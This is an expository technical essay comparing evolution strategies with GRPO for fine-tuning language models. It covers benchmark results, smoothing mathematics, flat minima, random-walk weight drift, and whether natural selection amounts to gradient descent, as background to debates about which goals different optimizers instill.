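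GRPO extracts much more information from one answer than an ES does. It uses the answer's text to compute a separate correction for every weight. The correction is crude because sound reasoning in a wrong answer gets the same negative score as the mistake that spoiled it. An ES uses only each copy's average score, not the text of its answers. If each copy answers 200 problems worth 1 point each, one correct answer raises that copy's average by 0.005.

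Qiu and colleagues argue that the ES still has an advantage on long answers. GRPO makes a random choice at every token, so the result depends more on chance as the answer gets longer. An ES makes one random draw per copy of the model, and that draw determines everything the copy writes.

### Results on arithmetic puzzles

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They trained seven models on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. The ES ran for 500 steps, with 30 copies of the model each answering 200 puzzles per step, for a total of 3 million graded answers. The gradient methods got the same number. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

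| Model | Before training | Best gradient baseline | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The ES beat the baselines on all seven models, using the same settings for each. The strength of this result depends on how well the baselines were tuned. For PPO (an older gradient method) and one implementation of GRPO, Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on each model and kept the best. They ran a second implementation of GRPO, and a variant called Dr. GRPO, on a software library's standard settings, without tuning them for the task. These untuned runs were the strongest baseline for six of the seven models.

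An independent group, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), got a different result in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They compared the same ES code with GRPO on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, GRPO scored 56.4% and ES 53.0% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while GRPO scored 37.6% and ES 15.2% with Llama-3.2-1B. The ES score for Llama is close to the 16.8% in the table, but the GRPO score is more than twice the best baseline there. Although the two groups measured accuracy somewhat differently, the gap suggests that the original baseline for that model was weak.

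The claim that an ES beats gradient methods on Countdown therefore looks doubtful. The weaker claim that it can often reach about the same reward is better supported. In every comparison that Abdi and colleagues ran, except Llama on Countdown, the two methods finished within about four percentage points of each other. Comparing the resulting models only requires that the two methods reach roughly equal reward.

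### Results in mathematics

Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The three saved versions they tested scored between 76.6% and 80.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, up from 53.0% before this training. Three published models that other groups trained with gradient methods scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. The ES versions also scored about the same as these models on four other benchmarks.

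The researchers had no separate validation set, so they used scores on the benchmarks themselves to choose which versions to present. They picked one of the three because it had the highest MATH500 score. They note that this is common practice, but it makes the ES results look somewhat better than they are.

The two methods differ more clearly when a model may answer each problem several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Ba and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on hard mathematics problems with each method, using the same amount of computation for both. The table shows the model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

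| | One answer | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7 | 77.4 |
| GRPO | 52.9 | 78.0 |
| ES | 49.9 | 78.9 |

GRPO improved single answers more, but the ES was slightly ahead with 32 attempts. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights, where the ES usually caught up at two attempts and was ahead with more. Several of its authors also worked on the original method, but Ba and colleagues are a separate group.

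The usual explanation is that GRPO keeps raising the probability of answers that already succeed, which leaves less probability for unusual answers that are also correct. Given enough attempts, some GRPO-trained models did worse than they had before training. This complicates any comparison of goals, because two copies that match on single answers may still differ in how varied their behavior is. An experimenter would have to check both the single answers and the variety.

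### ESSA and EGGROLL

Other groups have reduced the computing resources the search needs by restricting the noise. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) searches over far fewer numbers. It first uses gradient descent on worked examples to train LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model whose own weights stay fixed. It then breaks each adapter down into fixed directions and a short list of strengths, called singular values, and evolves only the strengths.

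ESSA uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which combinations of changes tend to work well together. Populations ranged from 96 to 608, and 192 worked best. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ESSA passed 80% accuracy in under 25 minutes, while GRPO took more than 50 minutes to get close to that accuracy on the same hardware. The paper gives one set of GRPO settings and doesn't report tuning them. ESSA is also less useful for isolating the effect of the optimizer, because gradient descent has already chosen the directions in which evolution can move.

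EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, keeps all the weights in play but gives the noise a simpler structure. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and an ordinary ES draws a random number for each. In its simplest form EGGROLL draws one number per row and one per column, 8,192 in all, and multiplies them to get the noise for each entry. In general, for a matrix with m rows and n columns, the noise is

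E = (1/√r) · A Bᵀ

where A is a random m × r matrix, B is a random n × r matrix, and r (the rank) is small, often 1. All copies share the original weights, so the hardware can do the expensive multiplication for many copies at once and then add a cheap correction for each. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in speed for billion-weight models with large populations.

The noise in each copy has a rank of only r, but the update adds up the noise of all N copies. Its rank can reach N × r, up to the limit set by the size of the matrix, so with enough copies the model can move in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under a simplified model of the reward, the shortcut adds only 0.098% more randomness to the update for matrices 4,096 wide.

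Because each copy takes little computing power, populations can be much larger, up to 1,048,576 in an experiment that trained a small language model from scratch. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 35% when trained with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. The model was an RWKV, a design that needs little memory per answer, and EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design.

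### What the method leaves out of evolution

An evolution strategy takes random variation and scoring from natural evolution, but not much else. It has no equivalent of biological development, because it adds the noise directly to the weights.

An ES also has no recombination in the biological sense. Sexual reproduction passes genes on intact, so a useful gene from one parent can end up beside a useful gene from the other. Specialists sometimes call its averaging step "recombination", but that step blends the noise from all 30 copies in every weight.

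The program discards every copy after scoring it, and the next 30 all start from the same averaged model. No copy becomes a parent, so there are no competing lineages in which two different solutions persist side by side until one replaces the other.

Genetic algorithms, which keep the best-scoring copies as parents of the next generation, are closer to natural evolution in this respect. But the examples that Qiu and colleagues cite involve far fewer weights. One line of work trained up to about four million weights using mutation alone. Another attempt trained about 9.5 million weights in a language model and did worse than a standard form of gradient descent.

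An ES can improve a model even when none of the offspring is better than the parent. Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, again with 30 copies per step. Early on, some copies beat the original model. Later, in almost every step, all 30 copies were worse, yet the model kept improving. By then, random changes of that size nearly always did some damage, but some did less than others, and the ES could still use those differences to choose which way to move the model. When the researchers moved the model a small distance toward the best copy alone, it improved more slowly than when they used the average. Rechenberg's original rule, which kept an offspring only if it beat its parent, would have made no progress in the steps where every copy was worse.

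## Is an evolution strategy just gradient descent by another route?

An evolution strategy (ES) doesn't calculate the gradient of the reward, but on average its steps follow the gradient of a close approximation to the reward. The noise scale σ determines how close the approximation is. When σ is small enough, an ES is a noisy form of gradient descent, so an experiment that fine-tunes the same model with both methods compares gradient descent with a noisier version of it.

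### Averaging over a cloud of models

Write R(θ) for the reward of a model with weights θ. An ES scores copies scattered around this model, not the model itself, and climbs their average reward. This average is the smoothed objective:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

Here ε is one copy's noise, and E means the average over all the noise the program could draw.

Sarkar and colleagues give the standard derivation of its gradient. J is a sum over every possible copy of that copy's reward times the chance of drawing it. Moving θ doesn't change the reward of any particular copy, only the chance of drawing it. For normally distributed noise, the chance of drawing a copy with weights x changes at a relative rate of (x − θ)/σ², and x − θ equals σε. The gradient is therefore

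∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[ε R(θ + σε)]

The program estimates the right-hand side by multiplying each copy's noise by its reward and averaging the results. Qiu and colleagues used this update rule but also standardized the rewards. Subtracting the mean reward leaves the average direction unchanged, because the noise averages to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes the length of the step.

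The formula contains no derivative of R, so it also works where R isn't differentiable. In the Countdown experiments, each copy of the language model always picked the most probable token, so a small change to a weight usually left the answer the same, until a token flipped and the reward jumped. The ordinary gradient of such a reward is zero almost everywhere. An ES gets a usable gradient by averaging the reward over nearby models, while GRPO gets one by sampling tokens from a single model and averaging over the answers. The two methods therefore maximize somewhat different quantities even when σ is tiny, unless the experimenter also scores the ES copies on sampled tokens.

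### When the noise is small

If R is smooth, a small enough piece of it is nearly a straight slope:

R(θ + σε) ≈ R(θ) + σ ε·∇R(θ)

Substituting this into the formula for ∇J eliminates the constant R(θ) term, because the noise averages to zero, and leaves the average of ε(ε·∇R). The random numbers for different weights are independent and have a variance of 1, so this average is ∇R. As σ shrinks, the ES follows the ordinary gradient.

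On a straight slope, standardizing the rewards then makes the average step's length equal to the learning rate, α, however steep the slope is. This is because the copies' rewards have a standard deviation of σ times the steepness, so dividing by that standard deviation cancels both σ and the steepness.

If researchers fine-tune a model both ways in this range and the two copies pursue the same goals in new situations, they learn little about natural selection. Both copies were already expected, on mathematical grounds, to move in the same average direction, and natural selection may not work in this range at all. A difference between the copies would be more informative, because something other than the average direction must have caused it.

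Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how closely an ES tracks the gradient. They used an ES to train a network with about 3.27 million weights to recognize handwritten digits, with 10,000 copies per step and σ = 0.002. At each step they also calculated the true gradient for the same batch of images, without using it in training. The correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient averaged 3.9%, while true gradients from two different batches had a correlation of about 39%. After 2,000 steps, the ES network still recognized 96.99% of the test digits, against 98.69% for gradient descent.

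They then ran gradient descent again, adding enough random noise to each gradient to lower its correlation with the true gradient to the same level. The learning curve almost matched that of the ES, including small bumps caused by the batches, which both runs used in the same order. In another test, gradient descent with a correlation of 20% reached 98.99% after 40,000 steps, close to the 99.11% it reached without added noise. An ES would need about 274,000 copies per step to reach that correlation.

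This is good evidence that an ES with small σ learns like noisy gradient descent, at least on an easy task. But Zhang, Clune and Stanley compared the networks' accuracy, not what they had learned, so two networks with matching curves could still differ on unusual images. Language models also have thousands of times more weights than these networks, and the ES uses far fewer copies to train them, so random drift makes up much more of each step.

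### How small is small enough?

Qiu and colleagues used σ = 0.001, but the noise changes every weight at once. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) show in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that the total distance from the original model to a copy is about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights this is about 84, or 84,000 times σ. The distance hardly varies from copy to copy, so the copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the original model. The ES therefore follows the true gradient only if the reward is close to linear across the whole sphere.

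Sarkar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of rewards, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as models grow only if the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. Noise near that threshold gives a critical regime, and the updates diverge if the noise shrinks too slowly. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, so σ = 0.001 is about 84 times larger. But the theorem describes how σ must change with model size, and the boundary depends on the reward, so it can't be used to determine which regime a single model is in. Training at σ = 0.001 clearly doesn't diverge.

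Dailey and colleagues found more direct evidence in the late training steps, where all 30 copies scored below the current model. On a straight slope, about half the copies would score above it, so the reward must curve noticeably across the cloud. This doesn't prove that the ES was heading somewhere different from gradient descent. If the reward is a perfect quadratic hill and the model is at the summit, every copy scores lower than the model, but blurring the hill leaves the summit and the uphill directions unchanged. Blurring changes the direction only if the reward curves more in some places than in others.

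### What larger noise adds

To see this effect, keep one more term of the expansion. Along with the slope, it contains (σ²/2) εᵀHε, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the reward bends. Averaging over the noise removes the slope term and all the entries of H that involve two different weights. Only the diagonal entries are left, and their sum is the trace of H:

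J(θ) ≈ R(θ) + (σ²/2) tr H(θ)

At a peak the reward bends downward, so the trace is negative and penalizes sharpness. The factor σ²/2 is only 0.0000005 when σ = 0.001, but the trace sums billions of entries, so the penalty can still be large.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this penalty in a close relative of an ES, which tries one random change and its mirror image at each step. In the simplest form of one example, two weights, y and z, must multiply to 1, and the error is (yz − 1)²/2. The error is zero when both weights are 1, and also when y is 10 and z is 0.1. But the second solution is fragile, because a small change in z gets multiplied by 10. With σ = 0.1, the average error over the cloud is about 0.01 around the first solution and 0.50 around the second. Gradient descent that starts near the second solution stays near it, while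 the random method drifts toward equal weights.

In a network that multiplied y and z, both solutions would produce the same output for every input. A preference for flat solutions may therefore change how a network stores something without changing what it does. This preference affects the network's goals only if one goal is more fragile than another.

When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, their estimate of the trace also fell during training. Their proof that the method finds the flattest solution assumes an error surface shaped like a single bowl, which language models don't have. They also cite evidence that ordinary gradient descent tends toward flat solutions when it trains on small random batches. Both methods may therefore favor flat solutions, with the ES favoring them more strongly.

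### Two peaks in ten dimensions

Where the noise is large enough, the penalty can make an ES prefer a worse solution. Imagine a reward that depends on 10 weights and has two bell-shaped peaks, far apart. The narrow peak has height 1.0. The broad peak has height 0.8 and is five times as wide. Blurring a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w with noise of scale σ reduces its height to

h · (w² / (w² + σ²))^(d/2)

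With d = 10, the exponent is 5. If σ equals the width of the narrow peak, that peak's height falls to (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and the broad peak's height falls to 0.8 × (25/26)⁵, or about 0.66. The table shows how these heights depend on the noise.

| σ as a share of the narrow peak's width | Narrow peak after smoothing | Broad peak after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
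| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The order reverses when σ is about 0.22 times the narrow peak's width. Below that value, the narrow peak is the better target for an ES, as it always is for gradient descent, and above it the broad peak is better. The number of dimensions makes a big difference. With a single weight and σ equal to the narrow width, the two heights would be 0.71 and 0.78, because noise in one direction is much less likely than noise in many to carry a copy off the peak.

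The formula also shows where the trace expansion stops working. For the narrow peak, the expansion gives 0.95 at σ = 0.1, which is right, but −4 at σ = 1, which is impossible because the reward is never negative.

An ES won't necessarily reach the peak that is higher after smoothing. It climbs from where it starts, so a distant peak may have no effect on it. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so an ES can easily reach only solutions near that model.

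### Robust walkers

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested how much smoothing matters, first on simple landscapes with two weights. In one, reward rises toward a central peak with a hole in the middle, where the reward is zero. An ES with σ = 0.16 moved to the middle of the hole because the cloud around that point had the highest average reward, even though the model at its center earned nothing. With σ = 0.002, the ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as a gradient method did.

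In another landscape, reward increased along a path that gradually narrowed. The gradient method followed the path to the end, but an ES with large σ stopped partway, once too many of its copies were falling off the sides. Large noise was an advantage in a third landscape, where a strip of zero reward separated the starting area from an area of higher reward. An ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the strip because some of its copies landed on the other side. When the researchers replaced the area of higher reward with more zero reward, the ES stayed where it was.

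Raisbeck and colleagues object that these demonstrations depend on having only two dimensions, where the cloud isn't a hollow sphere. They prove that with many weights an ES matches finite differences, a standard way to estimate a gradient by nudging the weights and comparing rewards. They suspect that evolution strategies work because they follow the gradient. However, their finite-difference method uses random changes as large as those of the ES, so it smooths the reward too. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues compared the ES with a method whose nudges were only 0.0000001. Both groups accept that an ES follows the ordinary gradient when σ is small, and neither shows that it must do so when σ is large.

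Lehman and colleagues also tested a much larger problem. They trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid robot walk, using an ES with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, or the gradient-based method TRPO. All three methods reached scores of about 6,000. For ten networks per method, they then made 1,000 randomly changed versions of each network and divided the median score of these versions by the original network's score. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

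The genetic algorithm did worst, even though, like natural selection, it passes on successful individuals intact. It needed mutations about a ninth as large as the ES noise to train at all, and its networks were less robust than TRPO's even against those smaller changes. So evolutionary methods don't always produce robust networks. The ES networks were robust because training had rewarded them for their average score under this kind of noise.

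Lehman and colleagues leave open whether a network that survives changes to its weights also copes better with changes in its surroundings. A robust evolved model could still have the wrong goal and pursue it reliably. Some researchers also use the smoothing to explain why evolution strategies may exploit a faulty reward less often, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Survival of the flattest

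Evolution in living populations can also favor broad peaks. When mutation rates are high, a very fit organism on a narrow peak has mostly unfit offspring. A somewhat less fit organism on a broad peak has offspring nearly as fit as itself, so its descendants can take over. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and researchers demonstrated it in 2001 with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. In the example with two peaks, the smoothed height at each point is roughly the average fitness of the mutated offspring of a parent at that point.

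*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) describes a more general connection. If a population's genes are normally distributed around an average, selection moves that average uphill on a fitness landscape smoothed by the population's spread. An ES with larger σ therefore resembles natural selection in a way that gradient descent on a single model doesn't. The resemblance is partial because an experimenter keeps σ fixed and equal in all directions, while a living population's spread depends on its history and can differ between traits.

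### Is natural selection gradient descent too?

Several authors have gone further and tried to show that evolution itself is a form of gradient descent. If they are right, the difference between evolution's random changes and gradient descent's calculated corrections matters much less than critics of the arguments from evolution think.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) proves a result for a method even simpler than an ES. The method keeps one network, adds a small random change to all its weights, and measures the resulting change in error, ΔU. It accepts the new weights if the error falls, and accepts them with probability e^(−βΔU) if the error rises, where β sets how strict the rule is.

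To see why this follows the gradient, pair each random change with its mirror image. For small changes, if one raises the error by 0.01, the other lowers it by about 0.01. With β = 10, the program always keeps the helpful change and keeps the harmful one about 90% of the time. Over many attempts, the surplus of helpful changes moves the network downhill, and the surplus is larger in directions where the slope is steeper. Averaged over all directions, the movement is

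change in weights per step = −(βσ²/2) ∇U

plus random noise. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the program never accepts a harmful change, the network still moves along the gradient on average, but the length of the average step no longer depends on the steepness.

They checked the result by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 7,489 weights, averaging the weights from 100 evolved runs gave almost exactly the network that gradient descent produced. Single runs scattered around that average, and in a noisier test with a finite β they looked little like the gradient path. A species is more like a single run than like the average of many. The match also held only for small changes to the weights. With larger changes, the networks could still learn but no longer followed gradient descent.

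A proof posted on an AI safety forum applies similar mathematics to natural selection. In its simplest version, each parent has two mutated offspring, and one of them becomes the next parent, with better odds for the fitter one. The average step then points along the gradient of fitness. This version assumes a fixed measure of fitness, a genome made of continuous numbers, tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction, and no mixing of genes between individuals. A rougher second version allows a larger population that exchanges genes, but it assumes that every mutation eventually spreads to everyone or dies out, which rules out the formation of new species.

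One critic denied that this makes the two methods equivalent. In the forum model, step size depends on the steepness of the slope in a way that a fixed learning rate doesn't reproduce. The noise also differs, because mutation noise is the same in every direction, while the noise in gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples and can push several weights together. The critic also expected a real population to split into separate streams instead of following one path.

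The critic's broader objection was that the result is almost inevitable. A method that only compares rewards within a tiny region and treats all directions alike can get a direction only from the gradient, and by that standard nearly every optimizer would count as gradient descent.

The proof's author replied that many popular variants of gradient descent also change their step size. His best guess, held with only moderate confidence, was that such differences don't matter for the conclusions people want to draw. He also considered the noise a minor detail, and said that both models capture the spirit of natural selection. The critic answered that people keep inventing new variants because the differences do matter, and that whether a detail is minor depends on the conclusion.

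The critic is right about this, and the details matter for the argument from goals, which concerns goals that earn the same training reward. Once a network earns full reward, the gradient can't move the weights toward one such goal over another, so noise and curvature have more influence on where the weights end up. A proof that leaves out noise and curvature can't establish that natural selection and gradient descent would lead to the same goal.

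### Two derivations from biology

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide up the change in a population's average traits. He rewrites it as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is how strongly success depends on each trait. M describes how much the population varies in each direction. If a population varies in leg length but not in skin thickness, selection can change the legs but not the skin. The term b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. When all the individuals are nearly alike, f becomes an ordinary gradient.

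Frank fits natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods into this equation, but he stresses that it is "not an empirical hypothesis". It labels the parts of any change, so it can't show that two methods will have the same results. The labels do help locate the differences. For example, in natural selection M depends on which genetic variants exist, whereas in a standard ES the experimenter makes the noise equal for every weight.

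Grimmer goes beyond labeling and derives working optimizers from population genetics. In his model a population's average genome moves in proportion to its variance V times the gradient of the logarithm of fitness, so V acts as the learning rate. Mutation adds a fixed amount μ² to the variance in every generation. To keep the variance manageable, he follows only a randomly chosen part of the population, and the random choice shifts the average. Keeping the accounts straight requires noise with a variance of exactly

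μ² − (V_next − V_now)

Gradient descent with this much noise faithfully simulates one line of descent within the population. If the learning rate stays constant, the noise only has to match what mutation contributes. If the learning rate falls, the noise has to be larger. Adam, the most widely used variant of gradient descent, can't simulate a line of descent without changes, because its momentum keeps the weights moving even where fitness is flat. A population has no momentum, so it can move there only by chance.

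Grimmer's derivation is the most biologically serious of the equivalence results. He criticizes the rule that Whitelam and colleagues use for accepting changes because it comes from physics and has no basis in population genetics. But his derivation assumes that organisms reproduce asexually, that their fitness doesn't depend on how common their rivals are, and that the variation within each tracked group is small compared with the features of the fitness landscape. Human ancestors reproduced sexually and competed with one another, so the derivation applies only loosely to their evolution.

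### What is left of the objection from blind search

These results refute the strongest version of the objection that natural selection searches blindly. A process that makes random changes and gets one score per individual can move in the same average direction as one that calculates gradients. Part of the difference between them is quantitative. With 10,000 copies per step, an evolution strategy matched the true gradient very poorly but still learned to read digits almost as well as gradient descent did.

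An ES still differs from gradient descent in two ways. It adds random movement in directions unrelated to the reward, and with larger σ it favors solutions that tolerate changes to the weights. Either difference could matter in the maze where every door is red. If the reward gradient early in training leads the network toward doors or toward red objects, both optimizers should usually produce the same goal. If both goals are still possible once the network earns full reward, the outcome may depend on which goal is more easily disrupted by changes to the weights, and the optimizers could then produce different goals.

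The equivalence results leave out the other differences that critics cite. They treat the genome as the mind itself, with no brain that learns during life and no culture to pass on what it learned. Fitness doesn't depend on rivals, and no breeder or developer changes the fitness measure when something goes wrong. Someone who believes that the human case resembles AI training can use these theorems against the claim that random search is different in kind from gradient descent, but not against Byrnes's comparison of evolution with engineers or Christiano's case for breeding.

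## Do the two methods change a model's weights in the same way?

An evolution strategy (ES) and GRPO, the standard gradient-based method, can bring a language model to about the same score while changing its weights very differently. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured the difference on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. They trained it on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 200 training examples for each task.

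ES scored 30 copies of the model per step, with a noise scale σ of 0.0015 and a learning rate α of 0.00075. GRPO had no KL penalty, so neither method's objective penalized moving away from the starting model. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly after training on each task separately.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
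| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO to reach these scores for 100 steps, and 11 times as much for 300.

The researchers also trained each model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps per task, and measured how far the weights had moved. The distance is the square root of the sum of every weight's squared change. After Countdown, the distance from the original model was 87.28 for the ES model and 1.00 for the GRPO model. Over the whole sequence, the ES model was 87 to 107 times as far from the original as the GRPO model.

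ES also changed many more weights than GRPO. About 88% of the weights in the GRPO model moved by less than 0.00001, compared with 2% to 4% in the ES model. The changes to a typical weight matrix had a stable rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions they span, of more than 1,000 for ES and 60 to 103 for GRPO.

Other groups found the same contrast but different ratios. Ba and colleagues found that ES moved models 41 to 44 times as far from their starting weights as GRPO did, and Abdi and colleagues found a ratio of about 1,000 after 500 steps. The ratio depends on when training stops, because the ES distance keeps growing. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the GRPO distance leveled off within about 50 steps. However, they steadily lowered GRPO's learning rate during training and kept the ES rate constant, which must explain some of the difference. Even the ES changes were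 small, at 2% to 4% of the length of the original weight vector in Ba and colleagues' measurements.

### A random walk through the weights

Suppose one weight has no effect on the reward. An ES still changes it, because every copy's noise includes a random change to that weight and the update averages the noise. In one step the weight moves by

(α/N) · (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

where each ε is one copy's noise on this weight and each Z is its standardized score. The weight doesn't affect the scores, so the noise is independent of them and has a variance of 1. The sum in brackets then has a variance of Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_N², and standardizing the scores always makes this total equal to N. The variance of the weight's movement is therefore (α²/N²) · N, or α²/N. More copies make the movement smaller but never eliminate it.

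For d such weights and T steps, the variances add up to an expected squared distance of

E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²dT/N

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, this equals 7,500, and its square root is 86.6. The table compares the formula's results with the distances Hoy and colleagues measured.

| After training on | Total steps | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
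|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula has no adjustable numbers and assumes that the reward has no influence, so nearly all of the ES movement must be a random walk. A typical weight moves only about 0.0014 in 100 steps, which is less than the noise scale. But across all 4 billion weights, a single step covers a distance of about 8.7, more than GRPO covered in its whole training.

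In longer runs of 500 steps, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted in Qwen3-4B and 2.4% faster in Llama-3.2-3B. The normalization weights, a very small group that rescales signals inside the network, departed most clearly from the prediction. In Llama, most of them moved quickly and then stopped, as they would if the reward held them in place. Ba and colleagues also found that most of the largest ES changes were in normalization weights. GRPO's largest changes were in the token input and output layers.

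### How a nearly random step can still help

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The best case for an ES is a straight slope on which nothing but the slope affects the scores. There, the part of a step that follows the gradient has an average length of α, while the random part has a length of about α√(d/N). The cosine between the step and the gradient is therefore about

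α / (α√(d/N)) = √(N/d) = √(30 / 4,000,000,000) ≈ 0.00009

An experimenter would need billions of copies per step to make even half of the squared movement follow the gradient.

Training still works, partly because the useful movement adds up while the random movement mostly cancels. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, 100 steps move the model 0.075 units along it, while random movement along that line typically amounts to only 0.0014. The rest of the 87 units of movement is in billions of other directions, so training can succeed only if moving in most of those directions does little damage.

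In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that random movement in the weights does little damage because the reward curves sharply in only a few directions and is almost flat in the rest. They tried 240 random changes on models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights and calculated how much the best of N changes would improve the reward. The gain leveled off at about 30 to 40 changes for every model size. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it may seem, because half of all random changes help on any straight slope, however many weights there are. The experiment still shows that curvature in all the other directions doesn't outweigh the slope when the changes are small.

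Ba and colleagues found that larger models may even need fewer copies. They trained models on school mathematics with 16 or 64 copies per step. With 16 copies, the average reward ended 0.035 lower than with 64 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but only 0.003 lower for one with 3 billion. They also took models trained with ES and undid the smallest weight changes. Accuracy stayed about the same until they had undone most of the changes, so most of them had contributed little to accuracy.

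Pretraining probably creates these favorable conditions. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) describes pretrained models as surrounded by many other models that are better at particular tasks. It suggests that pretraining puts a model in a broad region of good solutions, where only a few directions matter for any one task. It also cites work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to just 13 parameters.

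The random walk can eventually harm performance even on the training task. Liang and colleagues found that the training reward often rose, peaked and then fell when the settings stayed fixed. They attribute the rise to rapid progress in the few steep directions, and the fall to drift in the many shallow ones, which does damage more slowly. They saw a similar but noisier pattern with GRPO, which also has randomness in its updates.

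### Walking from one solution to the other

Two models with equal scores could be on separate peaks of the reward, with worse models between them. To check for this, Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two trained models:

θ(a) = (1 − a) θ_ES + a θ_GRPO

Setting a to 0 gives the ES model, 1 gives the GRPO model, and 0.5 gives the average of the two. If the models were on separate peaks, accuracy should have dropped somewhere between them. In tests at a = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it didn't drop significantly, and the mixtures often matched or beat both trained models.

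An ES with large noise can cross a gap that stops a gradient method, as it did in small simulated landscapes. With no barrier between the two models here, there is no sign that the ES crossed such a gap. Any difference between the models must come from their positions within one connected region of good scores.

The test would be stronger if the two models had started from different weights. The GRPO model is so close to the original model that the line from the ES model to the GRPO model runs almost straight back to the original. When the researchers moved the original model toward the GRPO model, accuracy rose steeply over a very short distance, so a mixture with half of GRPO's changes may already have much of GRPO's gain, whatever the ES changes add.

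More surprisingly, the two updates are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them was about 0.0001 after Countdown and 0.00027 after all four tasks. Two random directions among 4 billion weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the updates are more aligned than chance would explain. But if the ES update were GRPO's update plus a random walk, the cosine would be about 1/87, or 0.011, which is more than a hundred times the value measured after Countdown.

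So the ES reached the same accuracy while moving less than 1% as far as GRPO did along GRPO's direction. Either most of GRPO's movement is unnecessary for the score, or the two methods improve the score through different changes. Comparing two GRPO runs with different random seeds would help separate these explanations, because those runs might also have little of their direction in common.

### What happens to other abilities

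Hoy and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks not used in training. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions such as length limits. After the four tasks, the ES model had lost 3.7 points on MMLU, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On IFEval, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. The MMLU result is much stronger evidence because MMLU has 14,042 questions, while IFEval has 541, so the IFEval changes amount to only about 12 and 7 answers.

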